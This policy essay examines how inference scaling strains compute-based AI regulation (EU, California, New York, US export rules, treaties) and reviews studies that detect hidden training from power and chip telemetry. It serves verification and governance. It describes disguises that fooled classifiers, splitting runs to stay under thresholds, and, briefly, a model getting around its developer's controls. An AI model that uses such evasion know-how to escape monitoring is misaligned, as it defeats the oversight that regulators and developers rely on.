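Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examines how using more compute for inference affects regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He compares pre-training to educating a future employee, and inference to giving the employee more time to do the job. Developers had used most of their extra compute for pre-training. If they now use it for inference, the effects depend on whether the inference happens when customers use a model or inside the company as part of training the next one.

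In the first case, the model's weights matter less because someone who downloads or steals them still needs enough chips to run the model at full strength. The first models to match human experts might also have less effect than people expect, because each hour of their work could cost more than a person's. A company can spread inference across many smaller data centres, while a large training run usually needs a lot of computing power in one place. Since customers' spending now determines part of what a model can do, a threshold based on training compute no longer reliably separates strong systems from weak ones.

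Customers also stop getting the same product. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, that the era when rich and poor people used the same AI is over. OpenAI had by then begun selling a subscription at ten times the price of its ordinary one. Outside testers with ordinary accounts can't see what the most expensive subscription makes possible.

The second case is harder to predict. A developer could let a model reason at great length, train a new version to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. The developer might make rapid progress this way before the public saw any of the models. Much of the computation would count towards the EU threshold, because the Commission includes computation used to generate private training data. Californian and New York law don't expressly mention generating training data.

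In October 2025, Ord slightly weakened the argument in a revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that growth in inference during use would only "somewhat" lower the importance of models with published weights. The qualification makes sense. High prices limit how many people can use a model at full strength, but someone with a lot to gain, such as a hacker attacking one valuable target, may still be willing to pay for a lot of computation.

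### The defence of training compute as a first filter

AI governance researchers Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then use other evidence to decide what to do about them. On this view, a threshold works if it covers most dangerous models and exempts small developers.

SB 53 supports the same approach. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria and has some advantage on the third. Capability is what matters, but developers can only measure it after training, and inference compute depends on customers they may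 not have yet.

The British hacking tests also give the defenders some support. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Choosing the newer model made much more difference than multiplying the budget by ten. Part of that improvement came from better training data and methods rather than more training compute. But extra inference helped models that could already do some of the work, and it didn't raise an old model to the level of a new one.

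In the EU, a threshold based on training compute can trigger duties that continue after training. Once a model has systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, including while people use it. If the provider adds new tools or sells a larger reasoning budget, it should consider how these affect the risk, even though the weights are the same. Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for the threshold more than the case for the duties it triggers. The threshold fails when a model below it becomes dangerous with enough inference, as a later equivalent of R1 might.

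### Other ways to decide who has duties

A law could set thresholds for capability instead of compute, such as whether a model can carry out a complete attack on a company network. California and New York already require large developers to define their own capability thresholds and describe how they respond when a model reaches one. California State Assembly staff noted that SB 53, the state's law, sets no particular standard for these disclosures, so two companies could set very different thresholds.

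Regulators who set the lines themselves would need staff to run and check the tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) lists the Commission's lack of resources among the obstacles to a more qualitative approach. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, prefers rules that don't depend on a particular technology, and criticises one-dimensional compute thresholds for departing from the Act's original focus on what an AI system is for.

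Capability tests also have to specify a compute budget. The first version of the RAISE Act required developers to examine whether running a model with "increased computational resources" would make it more dangerous. The amendment removed that wording, which addressed exactly the weakness that Ord describes, and legislators should restore it. A developer could test each model with several budgets, including the largest it sells, and publish how performance changes. For a model with published weights, it would have to consider how much compute a well-funded attacker could afford.

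Others would like rules to cover inference more directly. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, criticises rules centred on training for missing the growth in inference compute. A threshold on total inference compute would be a poor remedy, because it would mostly measure a model's popularity. A chatbot that writes 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens in a day uses 1,000 times as many tokens as the largest attempts in the hacking tests. A limit on compute per task would track the danger more closely, but a user could split a task between accounts, and anyone who has downloaded the weights could ignore the limit.

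A third possibility is to regulate developers instead of models. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed duties that depend on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research. One company may train dozens of models, combine them, and change how they reason from week to week. A rule for the company covers all of this without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

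The revenue tests in California and New York are a step in that direction, but they apply only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have set the revenue test at $100 million instead of the final $500 million. A weakness of a company test is that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future, as California's legislators acknowledged in the law. Such a test would also miss firms that build powerful agents without training anything. In New York, a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that sold only the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent software, which more than doubled a model's score,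 would have no duties under the Act.

Duties that apply before a model is used internally address the part of Ord's argument about unreleased models. In California and New York, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the possibility that the model gets around the company's controls. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but those in New York need the regulator's agreement to do so.

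The EU's position is less clear. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the AI Act because they never release it. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that answers customers' complaints would probably count. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only to help build its successor. The American duties for such a model are much more explicit.

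## Telling training from inference from outside a data centre

Suppose a data centre operator rents 1,000 chips to a customer who says it will use them only to run a chatbot. If a law restricts training, the operator or an inspector needs a way to check this. Inspecting the customer's software and data could expose trade secrets and private conversations, so researchers have looked for signs of training that an outsider can measure, such as power use. In tests, their methods now recognise undisguised training more than 95% of the time. But the methods detect changes to a model's weights, and much of the computation used to develop a new model doesn't change weights.

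### What an outsider can measure

In a large training run, all the chips work on the same update. Each processes part of a batch, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe how a site's power use drops by about 30% when the chips switch from calculating to exchanging results, then rises again, roughly once a second. A chatbot's servers take on new requests and finish old ones at every step, so their power use varies without a steady rhythm.

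| Sign | Large training run | Running a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A regular cycle, about once a second | Irregular changes |
| Traffic between chips | All chips exchange weight changes at every step | Chips that share a copy of the model exchange intermediate results |
| Memory | Weights, plus the numbers needed to update them | Weights, plus stored results for each conversation |
| Length | Days to months | As long as the service runs, rising and falling with demand |
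| Data in and out | Mostly in, until the developer copies out the weights | Short questions in, answers out |

Training needs much more memory per weight than inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight because, besides the weight itself, it stores the gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Inference often needs only two bytes per weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, training would take about 1.6 terabytes and inference 200 gigabytes. A busy chatbot can fill the difference with stored conversations, so it helps to know how quickly the memory fills as well as how full it gets.

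Training and inference differ even more in traffic. If the chips exchange a two-byte change for each of the 100 billion weights, one update involves 200 gigabytes, as much data as 40 million chatbot answers the length of the bridge article.

An inspector can use a site's total energy use to tell training from inference only if they also know how many tokens the site processed. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass, a difference that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls a fundamental constraint. But a chatbot that processes three times as many tokens as a training run uses about the same total energy.

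### Where the signs blur

Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training, and generating a model's attempts at problems can take more computation than training on them. If the developer generates the attempts at one site and updates the weights at another, an inspector at the first site will find only inference. That site's power use would not show a backward pass, but it would need to receive new weights regularly, which might reveal its role in training.

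A data centre that generates synthetic data may not receive new weights. It could produce trillions of tokens for another company's training run and still pass an inspection meant to detect training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate those tokens would count towards the new model's training compute if the data stayed private.

Inference can also be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that inference on large batches, such as a bulk test of a model, can repeat the same steps on many chips at once and produce a rhythm like that of training. Whether a site triggers an alarm while generating synthetic data may therefore depend on how its operator schedules the work.

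Spreading training over many sites makes each site's share smaller and harder to recognise. A customer could split a run between cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. The companies would discover this only if each could recognise training on its own chips and they compared records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers an extreme case in which people train models effectively on thousands of consumer devices. Checks on AI chips would then no longer be enough.

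*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, because of these changes, the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The concern is well founded for rules about how developers make models. But changing a model's weights, a narrower activity, still leaves physical signs that inspectors can look for.

### How well the tests work

Early proposals assumed that training could be identified but did not show how. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips keep records that inspectors could check later, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help enforce AI rules. Three studies from 2026 tested ways to identify the type of workload.

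| Study | Where it measured | Data | Result for undisguised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings built into each chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 97.6% correct on kinds of work not used to build the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | 930 recordings, with 17 AI models and 25 other tasks | 97% correct |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated meter for a whole site | 200 simulated recordings of each kind | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

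Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They built a classifier, a program that uses these readings to tell training from other work. Across all their runs, nearly a third of which were disguised training, it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 62% of the time, because that was the share of runs that were training.

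The classifier also worked on new hardware. When the researchers built it with data from eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time on undisguised work. They then tried 20 families of disguise, testing each one on a classifier built without data from that family. Results were worst, at 43%, against a disguise designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. At least 99.6% of disguises that used several chips at once were detected, but the largest tests used eight chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

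These results rely on readings that an operator who controls the software could forge. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing, and they tested it on AI models that were not in its training data.

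The step that changes the weights was the easiest part of training to recognise. It moves numbers in and out of memory more than it calculates with them, so power use briefly drops. The researchers tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier built with examples of the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised that to at least 98%. They tested a single chip of one model, and an inspector would need physical access to use the method.

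A meter for a whole building would be much easier to install, but it records thousands of chips together. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. The program needed at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to capture a cycle that takes about a second.

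The program checks five minutes of readings at a time, and there are 288 such periods in a day. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a site that did no training would set off about three alarms every day. The researchers therefore combined the periods. For each one they calculated p, roughly the share of training-free periods that look at least as much like training, and converted it into a score:

e = 1 / (2√p)

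A period with p = 1% scores 5, and one with p = 50% scores about 0.7. The program multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with p = 1% would raise an alarm, because 5⁵ = 3,125. Of 2,000 simulated sites with no large training run, only three set off an alarm within a day.

The most effective disguise they tried hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of disguised runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers simulated inference with their own model, which they have not compared with measurements from a real site. If a real chatbot's power use is more regular than in the simulation, the test could raise many more false alarms.

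An inspector would need independent measurements of many real chips across a whole site, and none of these studies provides all of that. Rahman and Tajdari used many real chips but trusted the chips' own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp used an independent probe, but on only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues covered a whole site, but only in simulation.

### Proving that a site runs only inference

Finding training is easier than proving that none took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, suggests first excluding computers that could not support a large training run, such as an individual's PC. Inspectors would then check that the remaining chips were not being used for such a run.

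One way to tell training from inference is to account for all the computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count their activity. Suppose the meters on the 1,000 rented chips record 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The customer reports that its chatbot, which has 100 billion weights, processed four trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, that accounts for 8 × 10²³ FLOP and leaves 2 × 10²³ unexplained. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the remainder would be enough to train the same model on about 330 billion tokens. It could also come from long conversations, because the 2 FLOP estimate leaves out attention. The inspector would have to ask the customer, and would need some way to confirm the number of tokens.

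Under a more ambitious plan, chips would produce records of their work that outsiders can verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if such records cover nearly all of a site's significant work, they can show that no large unreported training run took place there. Inspectors could also check that every publicly available model matches a reported run. That would help them find a secretly trained model once its developer released it, but not one the developer kept for its own use.

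None of these approaches is ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the flexible hardware as at an early design stage. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need readings that nobody can alter, a secure way to send them, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method with measurements from real groups of chips but don't yet have the equipment.

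Chip records also can't reveal an undeclared data centre. The RAND paper suggests also using cameras, suppliers' records and public information such as news reports. It also suggests checking building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Some of these measures could begin before the new chips exist.

### What US export rules ask a cloud provider to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence. For years its rules mostly concerned where the chips were. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

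BIS partly closed this gap on 13 May 2025, but only for training. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that an exporter may need a licence if it has "knowledge" both that a cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also covers chips already in a data centre, and Americans who provide services.

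A footnote in the statement describes training as "feeding large quantities of data into the model while using optimization algorithms" to improve its performance. This covers pre-training and probably large-scale reinforcement learning, but a short fine-tuning run might not involve "large quantities" of data. The statement doesn't mention inference, and the activities it lists all concern training, although A&O Shearman, a law firm, summarised that day's guidance as a warning about both. The part about American services extends to work that "may assist" training, which could include using a model to generate synthetic training data, but the parts about chips have no such wording.

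If the 1,000-chip customer belonged to a Chinese company, running the chatbot would not be one of the listed activities. Training a model might be, and the operator could use a classifier to find out whether the customer was doing so. But a power meter can't show whether the model is meant for military intelligence, so the operator would have to learn that from contracts, the customer's background or its other work. BIS says companies may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out. It also published a list of warning signs and recommended checks, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

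The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does not distinguish between training and inference in its licence requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says in its summary that the aim is to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. Its fuller explanation refers to computing power for "training or running" them, and gives cyberattacks and weapons development as examples of the danger. The licence requirement applies if an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the listed countries.

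Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about four months to match the computation DeepSeek used to train V3.

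If the customer had rented 1,000 H100s, it would be over the threshold whether it trained a model or only ran the chatbot. Splitting the work between sites might not keep it under the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as one over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

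A cloud provider mainly has to know who owns its customer. BIS requires careful checks, including on indirect ownership. These can be hard when a customer rents through a reseller or a chain of companies, but banks and exporters are used to this kind of work. The checks also don't require the provider to tell training from inference.

The rule does depend on use in one case, because it exempts "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online shops and social media companies. A company has to train a recommender as well as run it, so a test that separates training from inference wouldn't identify one. None of the three classifiers is designed to distinguish recommenders from language models, and a provider would probably have to rely on the customer's description or inspect the customer's software.

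Ignoring the distinction makes the rule easier to apply and avoids the problem of sites that only generate training data. It also fits the evidence that extra inference can make a model more dangerous. But a Chinese company running an ordinary customer service chatbot abroad may now need a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could allow harmless uses, though it would then need a way to check what the customer did with the chips.

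### Proposed treaties

International proposals depend much more on the distinction. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed an agreement that would monitor training above certain amounts of computation, and restrict or prohibit some of it, while continuing to allow inference. Rahman and Tajdari point out that inspectors could enforce it only if they could tell the two apart. According to MIRI's verification report, governments would ideally ban dangerous AI development itself, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule, so the report focuses on detecting large training runs instead.

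A treaty's definition of training would determine what inspectors have to look for. If training means changing a model's weights, power meters and chip readings can provide evidence of it, but a country could generate unlimited synthetic data at sites that passed every inspection. If it means all the computation that contributes to a model, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, inspectors also have to find out whether text generated at a site was later used to train a model.

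A workable treaty could define training as changing a model's weights and separately require operators to declare large text-generation jobs and keep records of who received the text. Inspectors could compare those records with the declared training runs, but they would have less physical evidence for checking generation than for checking training. The limit on training should therefore be low enough to leave a margin for generated data that inspectors miss.
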